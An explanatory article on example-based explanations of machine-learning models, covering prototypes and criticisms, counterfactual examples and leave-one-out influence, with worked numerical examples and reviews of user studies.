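# From example-based explanations to training-data attribution: prototypes, counterfactual examples and influence functions

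## Explaining a prediction by pointing to examples

Example-based explanations use data points to explain a machine-learning model or one of its predictions. The more common feature-based explanations instead assign a number to each property of the input. For a medical prediction, a feature-based method scores how much the patient's age and weight counted, while an example-based method returns example patients. These may be typical patients from the records, a slightly altered version of the same patient for whom the prediction would have been different, or the past patients whose records most influenced the prediction. Methods for finding the last kind are called training-data attribution, and they score each training example by how much it contributed to a given model behaviour.

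Explaining a prediction by pointing to examples is appealing because people explain their own judgements this way. Abdelgawad, in *Explanations Through Examples*, describes a radiologist who justifies a biopsy by recalling a scan from years before with the same shape and edge. The approach suits images and short texts, which a person can take in at a glance, but a row from a table with three hundred columns explains very little.

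### A model of five patients

A model is a function that turns the features of a case into a prediction. Predicting how many days a patient will stay in hospital is a standard classroom task, and it appears in LMU's *ML-Basics In a Nutshell*, a set of introductory lecture slides from Munich. A straight line is enough for it:

$$\text{predicted stay} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 \times \text{age}$$

The two numbers $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the model's parameters, and they determine the line. A neural network's parameters also determine its function, but there are millions or billions of them and the function is far more flexible.

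The training examples are the data that determine the parameters. For example, five invented patients aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 stayed 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 days. The loss measures how badly the model does on one patient, here as the squared difference between the actual and the predicted stay. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss, which for these patients are $\theta_0 = -5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.2$. This line predicts stays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 days, so the losses are 1, 0, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10. For a new patient aged 80, the line predicts 11 days. That prediction is the query, the model output that someone wants to trace back to the training data.

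The gradient of a loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. The 70-year-old stayed two days longer than the line predicts, so raising either parameter a little would reduce that patient's loss. The 60-year-old stayed two days less than predicted, so lowering either parameter a little would reduce that patient's loss. At the trained values the five patients' gradients sum to zero, so the line stays where it is. If a patient whose stay lies off the line is removed, the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero, and refitting moves the line.

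Unlike a straight-line fit, a neural network has no formula that gives its best parameters directly. Training instead starts from random parameter values and changes them in many thousands of small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Retraining means running the whole procedure again, usually on altered data.

### Three questions that examples can answer

Someone who asks to see examples may only want to know what the data look like, and prototypes can show them. A prototype is a data point typical of the dataset, and a criticism is a data point that the prototypes represent badly. Among the five patients, the 50-year-old with a four-day stay would make a fair prototype, and the 70-year-old with the eleven-day stay a criticism. Anyone could pick both from the list of patients before a model existed, so a prototype chosen this way describes the dataset and is not evidence that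 the model relies on typical cases.

A patient who disputes a prediction usually wants to know instead what would have to change for the model to give another answer. Suppose the hospital reserves a rehabilitation bed for everyone with a predicted stay of ten days or more. The line reaches ten days at age 75, so the same patient at 74 would not get the bed. That imaginary 74-year-old is a counterfactual example, an input close to the original for which the model gives a different prediction. Molnar writes in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the main textbook on explaining models, that counterfactual explanations faithfully reflect the model's raw predictions. In the chapter *Methods Overview*, he contrasts them with LIME and SHAP, two popular feature-based methods that put an estimate of their own on top of the model. But finding the 74-year-old requires only the fitted line, so the answer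 would be the same if the hospital had deleted all five training records after fitting it.

Influence answers the question of which training data a prediction depends on, the only one of the three questions that is about training. In *Influential Instances*, another chapter of the book, Molnar explains that most explanation methods treat the model as fixed and vary the input, whereas here the model is treated as a function of the training data. The question is then what model other training data would have produced.

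Showing the most similar training examples explains a prediction if the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier labels an image with the most common label among, say, the three most similar training images, so those three images explain the prediction completely. In other models, even the straight line, the training examples most similar to the query may not be the ones that most influenced the prediction.

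### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to learn how much a prediction depends on a training example is to remove the example, retrain the model, and see how the prediction changes. This is called leave-one-out retraining. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024), a set of notes for a university course on neural networks, describes it as the common standard for the importance of a single data point. The table shows the results for the five patients, with the 80-year-old as the query. The last column gives influence-function estimates for the same removals, computed from gradients and curvature without retraining.

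| Patient left out | Stay in days | New prediction for the 80-year-old | Change from 11 days | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 2 | 12.00 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Age 40 | 3 | 11.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 50 | 4 | 11.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Age 60 | 5 | 12.43 | +1.43 | +1.00 |
| Age 70 | 11 | 7.00 | −4.00 | −1.60 |

The 70-year-old accounts for four of the eleven predicted days. The 30-year-old is the least similar to the query in age but has four times the effect of the 50-year-old. The 40-year-old has no effect, because that patient's stay lies exactly on the line. Molnar distinguishes outliers, which lie far from the rest of the data, from influential instances, whose removal changes the model, and notes that influence depends on the outcome as well as on the features. Here, the patients aged 30 and 70 are equally far from the average age, but their effects differ by a factor of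 four.

Statisticians used such deletion measures long before neural networks became common. DFBETA is the change in the parameters; for the 70-year-old it is −4 in $\theta_0$ and +0.1 in $\theta_1$. Cook's distance, from 1977, adds up the squared changes in the predictions for the whole dataset and scales the sum. Molnar's example uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the sex of penguins from body measurements. He retrained it 222 times, once without each training penguin. Removing the most influential bird shifted the predicted probability of "female" by 1.2 percentage points on average. Because a list of influential penguins would mean little to a reader, he fitted a small decision tree to the influence values, which showed that birds with deep bills had the most influence.

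The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024) starts by asking why a model labelled a photograph "dog". It then asks which training images were most responsible, and finally how the prediction would change without a given image. In its illustration, removing one image lowers confidence in "dog" from 82% to 79%. This defines the vague word "responsible" as the difference that one removal makes, which is measurable but narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

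If a sixth patient identical to the 70-year-old is added to the five, the line predicts 12 days for the 80-year-old. Leaving out either of the two identical patients lowers the prediction by one day, but leaving out both lowers it by five. Each has a small leave-one-out effect only because the other is still in the data. Large datasets are full of near-duplicates, so every single example can have a low score even when the prediction depends strongly on the group.

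Neural network training starts from random values, so two networks trained on identical data end up with different parameters. Part of any difference seen after removing an example is therefore due to chance. To isolate the effect of one example, an experimenter has to train several networks with it and several without it, then compare the averages.

That multiplies an already impractical amount of computation. In Molnar's example, a model takes one day to train and has 1,000 training examples, so a thousand retrainings, one after another, take almost three years. Abdelgawad's example has 50,000 training examples and so needs 50,000 trainings. Molnar expects deletion diagnostics to work even for large neural networks in ten years, since computations unthinkable twenty years ago now run on a phone. This looks optimistic, because training sets have grown along with computing power. Rohit and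 Laird say a full leave-one-out evaluation takes too much computation to be practical for today's datasets. This explains the interest in estimates like those in the table's last column.

### Comparing estimates with retraining

An estimate of this kind is useful as a stand-in for retraining only so far as it agrees with retraining. Researchers usually test this on a sample of examples small enough to retrain for, and report a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Write $a_i$ for the actual change when example $i$ is missing and $e_i$ for the estimated one, with a bar for the average. Pearson correlation is then

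$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(e_i-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the paired values, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and −1 when they lie on a falling one. A value near 0 means that no straight line describes the relation well. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, where the smallest value in each list has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. It equals 1 whenever both lists put the examples in the same order, however uneven the gaps between values.

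The last two columns of the table have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 1, yet the estimated effect of removing the 70-year-old is −1.6 days, while retraining gives −4. Neither coefficient reflects this error because neither depends on scale, so doubling or halving every estimate leaves both unchanged. A high correlation is evidence that one patient affected the prediction more than another, but it doesn't justify a claim such as "without this patient, the prediction would have been seven days."

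Pearson and Spearman correlation can also disagree sharply. Suppose the 70-year-old keeps the estimate of −1.6, but the order of the other four patients' estimates is exactly reversed. Pearson correlation is still 0.80, because one large effect matched to the right patient dominates the sums, while Spearman correlation drops to 0. These estimates would still be good enough for finding the single most damaging record, but not for ranking the whole training set. Spearman correlation counts every position equally, so disorder among hundreds of examples with almost no effect can lower it even when the few important ones are in the right place.

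### How textbooks and courses arrange the subject

Molnar's book used to have a separate part for example-based methods, alongside parts on model-agnostic methods (those that work for any model) and deep learning. In version 2.0 (March 2022), Molnar removed that part and sorted the methods by scope instead. The third edition (2025) lists counterfactual explanations among the local methods, which explain single predictions, and prototypes and criticisms among the global methods, which describe a whole dataset or a model's average behaviour. It puts influential instances under the interpretation of neural networks. This is a little odd because leave-one-out retraining works for any model, and the chapter demonstrates it on a random forest, a type of model to which influence functions do not apply.

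Other texts still use the older grouping. Abdelgawad covers prototypes and influence functions in one chapter, and the Springer book chapter *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2026) includes data attribution among its keywords.

University courses tend to skip prototypes and go further into how training data shapes predictions. The Pennsylvania lecture groups counterfactuals with feature attribution, then moves from influence functions to datamodels, which predict a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. Rohit and Laird start with leave-one-out retraining, continue with influence functions, and end with a language model with 52 billion parameters. The University of Maryland's *CMSC848R* (2025), a course on interpreting language models, covers both their internal mechanisms and the attribution of their behaviour to training data. Stanford's *CS525* (2026)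 is a course on training data for AI rather than explainability, and its session on data attribution and influence functions comes right after two weeks on assembling data for language models.

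## Prototypes and criticisms: summarising a dataset with a few of its members

Anyone can pick out a typical member and an odd one from a list of five patients, but not from a million photographs, so large datasets need a rule for choosing them. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed MMD-critic, which selects both typical examples, called prototypes, and odd ones, called criticisms. Molnar's book uses this method to teach the subject. Older methods such as k-medoids, which clusters the data and returns the most central member of each cluster, find prototypes but no criticisms. In their slides on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues say they wanted both because people over-generalise from typical examples and a summary of a dataset should include its minorities as well as its majorities.

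### How MMD-critic chooses

MMD-critic relies on a kernel, a function that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. A common choice is the radial basis function kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$$

where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the distance between the points. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The scaling parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls.

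A kernel makes it possible to compare a whole dataset with a small selection from it. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the data and $z_1,\dots,z_m$ for the selected prototypes. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, the "MMD" in the method's name, is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity of the data points to one another, which doesn't depend on the prototypes selected. The middle term subtracts twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, so the total is lower when the prototypes lie where the data are dense. The last term is the average similarity among the prototypes, which raises the total when they are near-copies of one another. A lower total means a better summary, and the terms would cancel to 0 if the entire dataset were selected.

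There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten points from a thousand, too many to try, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search. It tries every point as the first prototype, keeps the one that gives the lowest MMD², then tries every remaining point as the second, and so on. Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible score, where the score is the first term minus MMD². Jitkrittum (2017) sets out the conditions in journal-club slides on the paper. One of them requires the similarity between any two different points to be below roughly $1/n^3$. For a thousand points that is one in a billion, so the guarantee covers only kernels that assign almost no similarity to different points. The search may still work well with other kernels.

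To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares the density of data and of prototypes at a single point:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}k(x,z_j)$$

A positive $f(x)$ means that the data are denser near $x$ than the prototypes are, and a negative value means that they are sparser. A second greedy search picks the criticisms from the points that are not prototypes. It favours points where $|f|$ is large and adds a bonus for diversity so that the criticisms do not all come from the same region. The bonus is the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix. For two criticisms with similarity $s$ it equals $\log(1-s^2)$, which is about −0.01 for a similarity of 0.1 and −3.9 for a similarity of 0.99.

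Before MMD-critic, *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* used the witness function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data. MMD-critic instead compares the dataset with prototypes chosen from it, so a large witness value indicates data that the prototypes represent poorly, not necessarily a fault in any model.

### Four numbers worked by hand

Suppose a dataset contains four numbers, 0, 1, 2 and 8, and the kernel is $\exp(-(x-y)^2)$, so that $\gamma=1$. Numbers that differ by 1, such as 0 and 1, have a similarity of $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$, while 0 and 2 have a similarity of $e^{-4}\approx 0.02$. The similarity between 8 and each of the other numbers is practically zero.

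| Point | Mean similarity to the data | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness value when 1 is the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.84 | +0.25 |

The point 1, for example, has a mean similarity of $(0.37+1+0.37+0)/4\approx 0.43$. With a single prototype, the first term of MMD² is always 0.34 and the last is always 1, so the point with the highest mean similarity gives the lowest MMD². That point is 1, and its MMD² is $0.34-2\times 0.43+1\approx 0.48$.

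The witness value at 8 is the mean similarity of 8 to the data, 0.25, minus its similarity to the prototype, 0, which gives 0.25. The value at 1 is larger in magnitude, but 1 is the prototype and so cannot be a criticism. The criticism is therefore 8, the outlier.

### What the selection depends on

If the user asks for two prototypes instead of one, the greedy search adds 8, because the pair 1 and 8 has an MMD² of 0.16 and the other pairs containing 1 have 0.25. The point 8, previously a criticism, is now a prototype, and 0 and 2 tie as the worst-represented points. Molnar warns that the line between prototypes and criticisms depends on an arbitrary cut-off in this way. He suggests plotting MMD² against the number of prototypes and stopping where the curve flattens. Here MMD² is 0.48, 0.16, 0.07 and 0 for one to four prototypes, which favours two.

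The kernel matters just as much. With $\gamma=0.01$ the similarity falls far more slowly with distance, and 2 and 8 have a similarity of 0.70. The best single prototype is then 2, because the distant 8 now pulls it to the right. The witness value at 8 shrinks to 0.01, and the criticism becomes 1, the previous prototype, whose witness value is −0.09. Kim and colleagues list the effect of the kernel and a rule for choosing the number of prototypes among their open problems.

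A third choice is which features the kernel compares. MMD-critic uses every feature, including any that are irrelevant to the question, and raw pixels represent the content of a photograph poorly. For photographs of dogs, Kim and colleagues therefore replaced each image with an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers computed by a neural network. The resulting criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion and in costumes.

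### Using prototypes to explain a model

Molnar describes three uses for the method. The simplest is to learn what is in a dataset, as with the dogs. Another is to build a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares a new case only with the prototypes. Kim and colleagues used such a classifier to check their selections on scanned handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. According to Jitkrittum, it made about as many errors as classifiers built with older selection methods, or fewer, and its advantage was clearest with few prototypes.

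The last use is to check any trained model's predictions on selected prototypes and criticisms. Among the five hospital patients, the line's prediction is closer for the 50-year-old prototype than for the 70-year-old criticism. Molnar's example is the Google image classifier that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. A model can be 99% accurate and still make this mistake. Nobody can check every prediction on a huge dataset, but a team could check a few thousand prototypes and criticisms. Molnar doesn't promise that this would have caught the error.

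This procedure does not use the model to choose the examples, but it can if the kernel compares the model's internal representations of the images (its latent space) instead of the images themselves. According to the documentation page *Prototypes* by DEEL-AI, a developer of explainability software, raw inputs give prototypes of the dataset, while the latent space gives prototypes relevant to the model. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) bases the choice on the model's classifications, changing each image in small steps designed to make the model misclassify it. Images that keep their label after ten steps serve as prototypes, and images that lose it after one step serve as criticisms. In the paper's own comparison, this selection did better than both MMD-critic and random examples.

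### Studies with people

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether prototypes and criticisms help people classify images. Participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned each new photograph to one of them. In the four conditions, they saw all the images in each group, only prototypes, prototypes and criticisms, or a random sample. According to the paper's account, which Jitkrittum reproduces, four men took part, each answering 18 scored questions after 3 for practice.

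| Condition | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |

The method's designers hoped for this ordering, but four participants are too few to establish it. The top two rows differ by only 12.5 percentage points, and their standard deviations were 20 and 41. The slides for the paper list three participants, not four. One reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much, since no condition tested them. Another objected that the paper did not compare its criticisms with any existing method for detecting outliers. Even with a larger sample, the study would have tested only whether prototypes convey what a group looks like, because participants had to recognise animals, not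 predict a model's decisions.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed people a neural network driving a car in a simulator. One group of 25 people watched it without an explanation, and another group of 25 also saw prototypical driving situations. Both groups gave similar ratings in scenes like those in its training. The paper concludes that the prototypes helped people anticipate failures in unfamiliar scenes but did not raise overall confidence. This study is closer to the question of interest, but it compared prototypes only with no explanation, so it leaves open whether they work better than other kinds of help.

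Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, compared two ways of choosing examples to explain a prediction. They asked 98 English speakers to judge whether a neural network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of which the network had misread. Each digit appeared with three training images from the class the network had predicted. One group saw the training images most similar to the digit in the network's features, while the other saw images that best matched the typical form of the predicted class. The second group judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per digit, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the first group. The second group was also more doubtful of the misreadings, but no less confident in the correct readings. Trust in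 the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

The examples that worked better were less similar to the digit in question. This is probably because they showed people what the digit normally looks like, so that a misread one stood out. That is useful for catching errors, but a good handwriting chart might do the same without containing any information about the network. The study had no group working without examples, so its results don't show how much the examples helped.

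Examples can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) review earlier experiments with mixed results. In a 2023 experiment on predicting incomes, example-based explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right, compared with no AI assistance. In a stock-trading experiment from the same year, people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations. In Cau and Spano's own experiment, 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation, including example-based. They highlight a gain in accuracy from counterfactual explanations.

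Loan applications are rows in a table, and long rows make poor examples. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) still argue for prototypes in this setting, but as prototypical parts, meaning a few related columns with typical values. They add that nobody has yet made this work for tables. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the user study it cites to show that people prefer examples to feature scores covered images, text and audio, not tables.

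### What a prototype is evidence of

Karolczak and Stefanowski also make the stronger claim that prototypes confirm that a model is interpolating between known examples and not extrapolating into sparse regions. A nearby prototype does show that there are plenty of data around a query, but it doesn't show how the model uses them. The model may be relying on a watermark that most of the photographs share. Abdelgawad similarly writes that prototypes show the reader what the model "has internalised as typical". MMD-critic on raw inputs cannot support that claim, because it doesn't use the model. The claim is fairer when the kernel compares a model's internal representations, because the prototypes are then typical members of the data as that model represents them.

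Some models contain prototypes by design, so the prototypes are part of the calculation behind a prediction. ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, compares patches of a new image with prototype patches that it learned in training, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results. In Abdelgawad's illustration, a patch with similarity 3.92 to a sparrow prototype and a weight of 1.05 contributes 4.12 to the score for that species. But the score does not show what the network would have learned if the photograph behind that prototype had been missing from the training set.

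No prototype method measures that effect. MMD-critic can even select prototypes from test images that the model never trained on. Among the five patients, the typical 50-year-old is a natural prototype, but the 70-year-old, the criticism, has far more influence on the prediction for the 80-year-old.

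## Counterfactual examples: the loan applicant who would have been accepted

A counterfactual example, such as the 74-year-old who would not have got the rehabilitation bed, explains a single decision, whereas prototypes summarise a dataset. In the usual illustration, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have lent to the same person on £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, during a dispute over the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They argued that the law contains no binding right to an explanation of automated decisions, that laypeople could make little use of a description of a model with millions of parameters, and that companies want to keep their models secret. A counterfactual avoids these difficulties because finding one requires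 only the model's outputs for altered inputs. It can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model calculates the probability of accepting an applicant as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=0.1\times\text{income}-0.05\times\text{debt}-3$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The first formula, the logistic function, turns any score $s$ into a probability, and a score of 0 into exactly 0.5. The bank lends when the probability is at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 has a score of $4-2-3=-1$ and a probability of about 0.27, so the bank refuses.

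The applicant's score has to rise by 1 for the loan to be accepted. Raising income to 50 would be enough, as would cutting debt to 20, or raising income to 45 and cutting debt to 30. Any other combination in which income equals 30 plus half the debt would also work. The model gives all of these the same probability, 0.5, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

### Finding the closest counterfactual

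Wachter and colleagues choose the closest one. For an original input $x$, a model $f$ and a wanted output $y'$, they search for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output and the target output. The second, $d$, is the distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the gap counts relative to the distance. If $\lambda$ is small, changing nothing gives the lowest total. Suppose only the applicant's income can change, and each extra 10 of income adds 1 to the distance. With $\lambda=100$ the best income is 49.2, for a probability of 0.48, and with $\lambda=1000$ it is 49.9, for a probability of 0.498. In practice the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random inputs, and the different solutions can serve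 as alternative counterfactuals.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{j}\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j},\qquad \text{MAD}_j=\text{median}_i\,\bigl|x_{i,j}-\text{median}_l(x_{l,j})\bigr|$$

where $j$ runs over the features. The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature varies in the data. For incomes of 30, 35, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, the deviations from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 50, and their median is 10. If the richest person earned 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely.

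The table compares four counterfactuals for the refused applicant. The last column uses the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared changes without scaling them.

| Counterfactual | MAD 10 for both features | MAD 10 for income, 30 for debt | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Income 40, debt 20 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 400 |
| Income 45, debt 30 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 125 |
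| Income 48, debt 36 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 80 |

Each distance measure picks out a different counterfactual as the closest, although the model is the same throughout. Whether the bank tells the applicant to earn more or to owe less depends on how widely debts vary among the people in its dataset.

The table also helps with a disagreement about how many features the method changes. Wachter and colleagues chose their distance partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged. In the counterfactuals chapter of Molnar's textbook, Dandl and Molnar object that it does not favor changing fewer features, since changing ten features by 1 gives the same distance as changing one feature by 10. That is true of two changes at equal distance, but features usually differ in how far they move the prediction per unit of distance. In a linear score like the bank's, the smallest sufficient change under their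 distance is made entirely to the most effective feature, while the squared Euclidean distance spreads the change over both features.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The network predicted a below-average result for a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With the unscaled Euclidean distance, the closest counterfactual with an average prediction had a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the MAD-scaled distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

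For both black students among the five examples, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, "you would have got the loan with an income of 50" doesn't mention debt, which the bank's formula also uses.

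### Further criteria, and a method that applies them

Choosing counterfactuals only for their closeness to the original case can produce strange examples, so textbooks add criteria. A good counterfactual changes few features, and its values are plausible, unlike those of a flat with ten rooms on 20 square metres. Several diverse counterfactuals are also better than one, because a change that is easy for one person may be out of reach for another. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the software package *counterfactuals*, add that the person should be able to make the changes and that the changes should respect cause and effect among the features. Most methods ignore cause and effect because the causal structure is rarely known.

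Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method, MOC, that treats four of the criteria as separate quantities to minimise:

- the gap between the prediction and the wanted range;
- the distance from the original input;
- the number of changed features;
- the distance from the nearest real data points, as a measure of plausibility.

Both distances are Gower distances, which average the differences over all features. For a numerical feature, the difference is the size of the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if the value changes and 0 if not.

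MOC searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with randomly altered copies of the input, combines the better ones, makes small random changes to the results, keeps the best and most varied half, and repeats. It has no $\lambda$ to set because it doesn't add the four quantities together. It returns every candidate for which no other candidate is better on one quantity and at least as good on the rest.

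Dandl and Molnar give the example of a 58-year-old woman in an unskilled job who wants to borrow 6,143 over 48 months. A model gives her a 24.2% probability of being a good credit risk, and the search looks for changes that would raise this above 50%. All ten of the best counterfactuals shorten the loan to between 23 and 28 months. Seven also make her younger, and four make her a man. Dandl and Molnar read the change of gender as a sign of gender bias in the model. The counterfactual closest to the original changes two features, her job and the length of the loan, while the one closest to the real data changes four.

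A user can rule out impossible changes by fixing some features in advance. In an example from the software paper, a customer had a 38.2% probability of being a good risk, and the search had to raise this to at least 60% without changing age or length of employment. Of the 53 candidates MOC returned, only 22 reached the target, and all 22 reduced the loan amount.

The paper also compared MOC with two other methods on six datasets. WhatIf returns the most similar existing data point that has the wanted prediction, so its examples are always realistic, but they changed the most features. NICE starts from a similar data point and copies its values into the original input one at a time until the prediction changes. Its examples were closer to the real data than MOC's, but further from the original input. MOC did slightly better than NICE on the criteria combined, though the ranking again depends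 on which criterion matters most to the user.

### Objections

Counterfactual examples can conflict. In one, the applicant is accepted with a higher income; in another, with the same income but less debt. Dandl and Molnar call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several people give contradictory accounts of a killing. The usual response is to show several counterfactuals and let the person choose. This works for the loan because either change would lead the model to accept the applicant. It works less well with 22 valid counterfactuals, because someone has to decide which to show, usually the bank, which has interests of its own.

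Another objection is that the advice may be impossible to follow. Holding age and sex fixed solves the simplest cases, but other features can also change together. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) points out that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. It proposes searching for the smallest set of actions instead, which requires knowing what each action causes. Suppose the refused applicant takes on extra work worth 5 a year and spends the money on debt for two years. Their income is then 45 and their debt 30, and the bank would accept. The applicant made one decision, but the MAD-scaled distance counts it as two separate changes.

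Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption that features change independently by noting that counterfactuals can also expose errors in the data. If the bank has recorded an income of 40 when the true figure is 50, correcting the error changes only that feature, and the counterfactual shows that the mistake decided the outcome. They add that an accurate causal model would be extremely hard for companies to build and explain. Their defence is convincing when the counterfactual is used to check or contest a decision. The LMU lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations* list four ways to read a single credit counterfactual: as guidance, as a reason, as a ground to contest the decision and as a sign of bias. Only guidance requires that the person can make the change.

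Guidance also assumes that the model will stay the same, which *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists among the implicit assumptions of existing methods. If the applicant raises their income to 50, but the bank has meanwhile retrained its model and the constant in the formula has moved from −3 to −3.5, the probability is 0.38 and the bank refuses again. A counterfactual for one model may also fail for another equally accurate model, according to research reviewed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021).

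The most serious objection is that a change can alter the prediction without altering what the model is meant to predict. An applicant who borrows 20 from a relative to pay off recorded debt now has a predicted probability of 0.5 but owes as much as before. Adversarial examples are an extreme case, in which changes that people barely notice lead a classifier to give an image a different label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that, with a suitable distance measure, finding such an image is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They conclude that a counterfactual must be realistic as well as close to the original input, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images.

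Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic does not solve the problem of the borrowed 20, because many real applicants have a debt of 20. Freiesleben argues in a doctoral thesis at LMU that advice should aim to improve the person's actual qualification, here the ability to repay, and not just the prediction. This is a better goal, but it requires knowledge of what causes people to repay loans, which the model doesn't contain.

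### User studies

Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people have had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews one in which participants saw an app's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new cases. Those given counterfactual explanations understood the app better than those given causal explanations or none. In another experiment, counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge of the subject compared with no explanation, and participants followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes what appears to be this second experiment, which used a simulated app for managing blood sugar, and reports that the explanations did not help people predict the correct insulin dose. Cau and Spano, however, found a gain in accuracy in their loan experiment.

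These results are compatible because predicting what a system will do is a different task from choosing the right dose. A counterfactual gives information about the model, which helps in choosing the dose only if the model is right.

Other studies ask people what they think of the explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals on four-point scales for qualities such as how satisfying they were. Such ratings alone can't show whether people understand. *Features of Explainability* notes that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex causal mechanisms, so it also measured how accurately participants predicted the system's decisions.

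Ratings are better evidence on which counterfactual to show. In a pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the usual measures, such as closeness to the original, often disagreed with what people preferred. Its model of users' preferences picked the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time and agreed with people 34% better than the usual measures did. According to studies cited in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally find counterfactuals more useful for deciding what to do than scores for each feature, but counterfactuals that don't fit their needs may be worse than those scores.

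Participants in these studies may also differ from the people who need the explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) recruited 236 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Nearly all had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had just been refused a loan because of the model.

### Changing the input or changing the training data

This method uses data only as a standard of comparison. The MAD measures how much each feature varies, and MOC's plausibility criterion measures how far an example lies from real cases. Neither shows how the training data produced the model. Dandl and Molnar note that counterfactuals can explain any system that turns inputs into outputs, including a set of handwritten rules, which has no training data.

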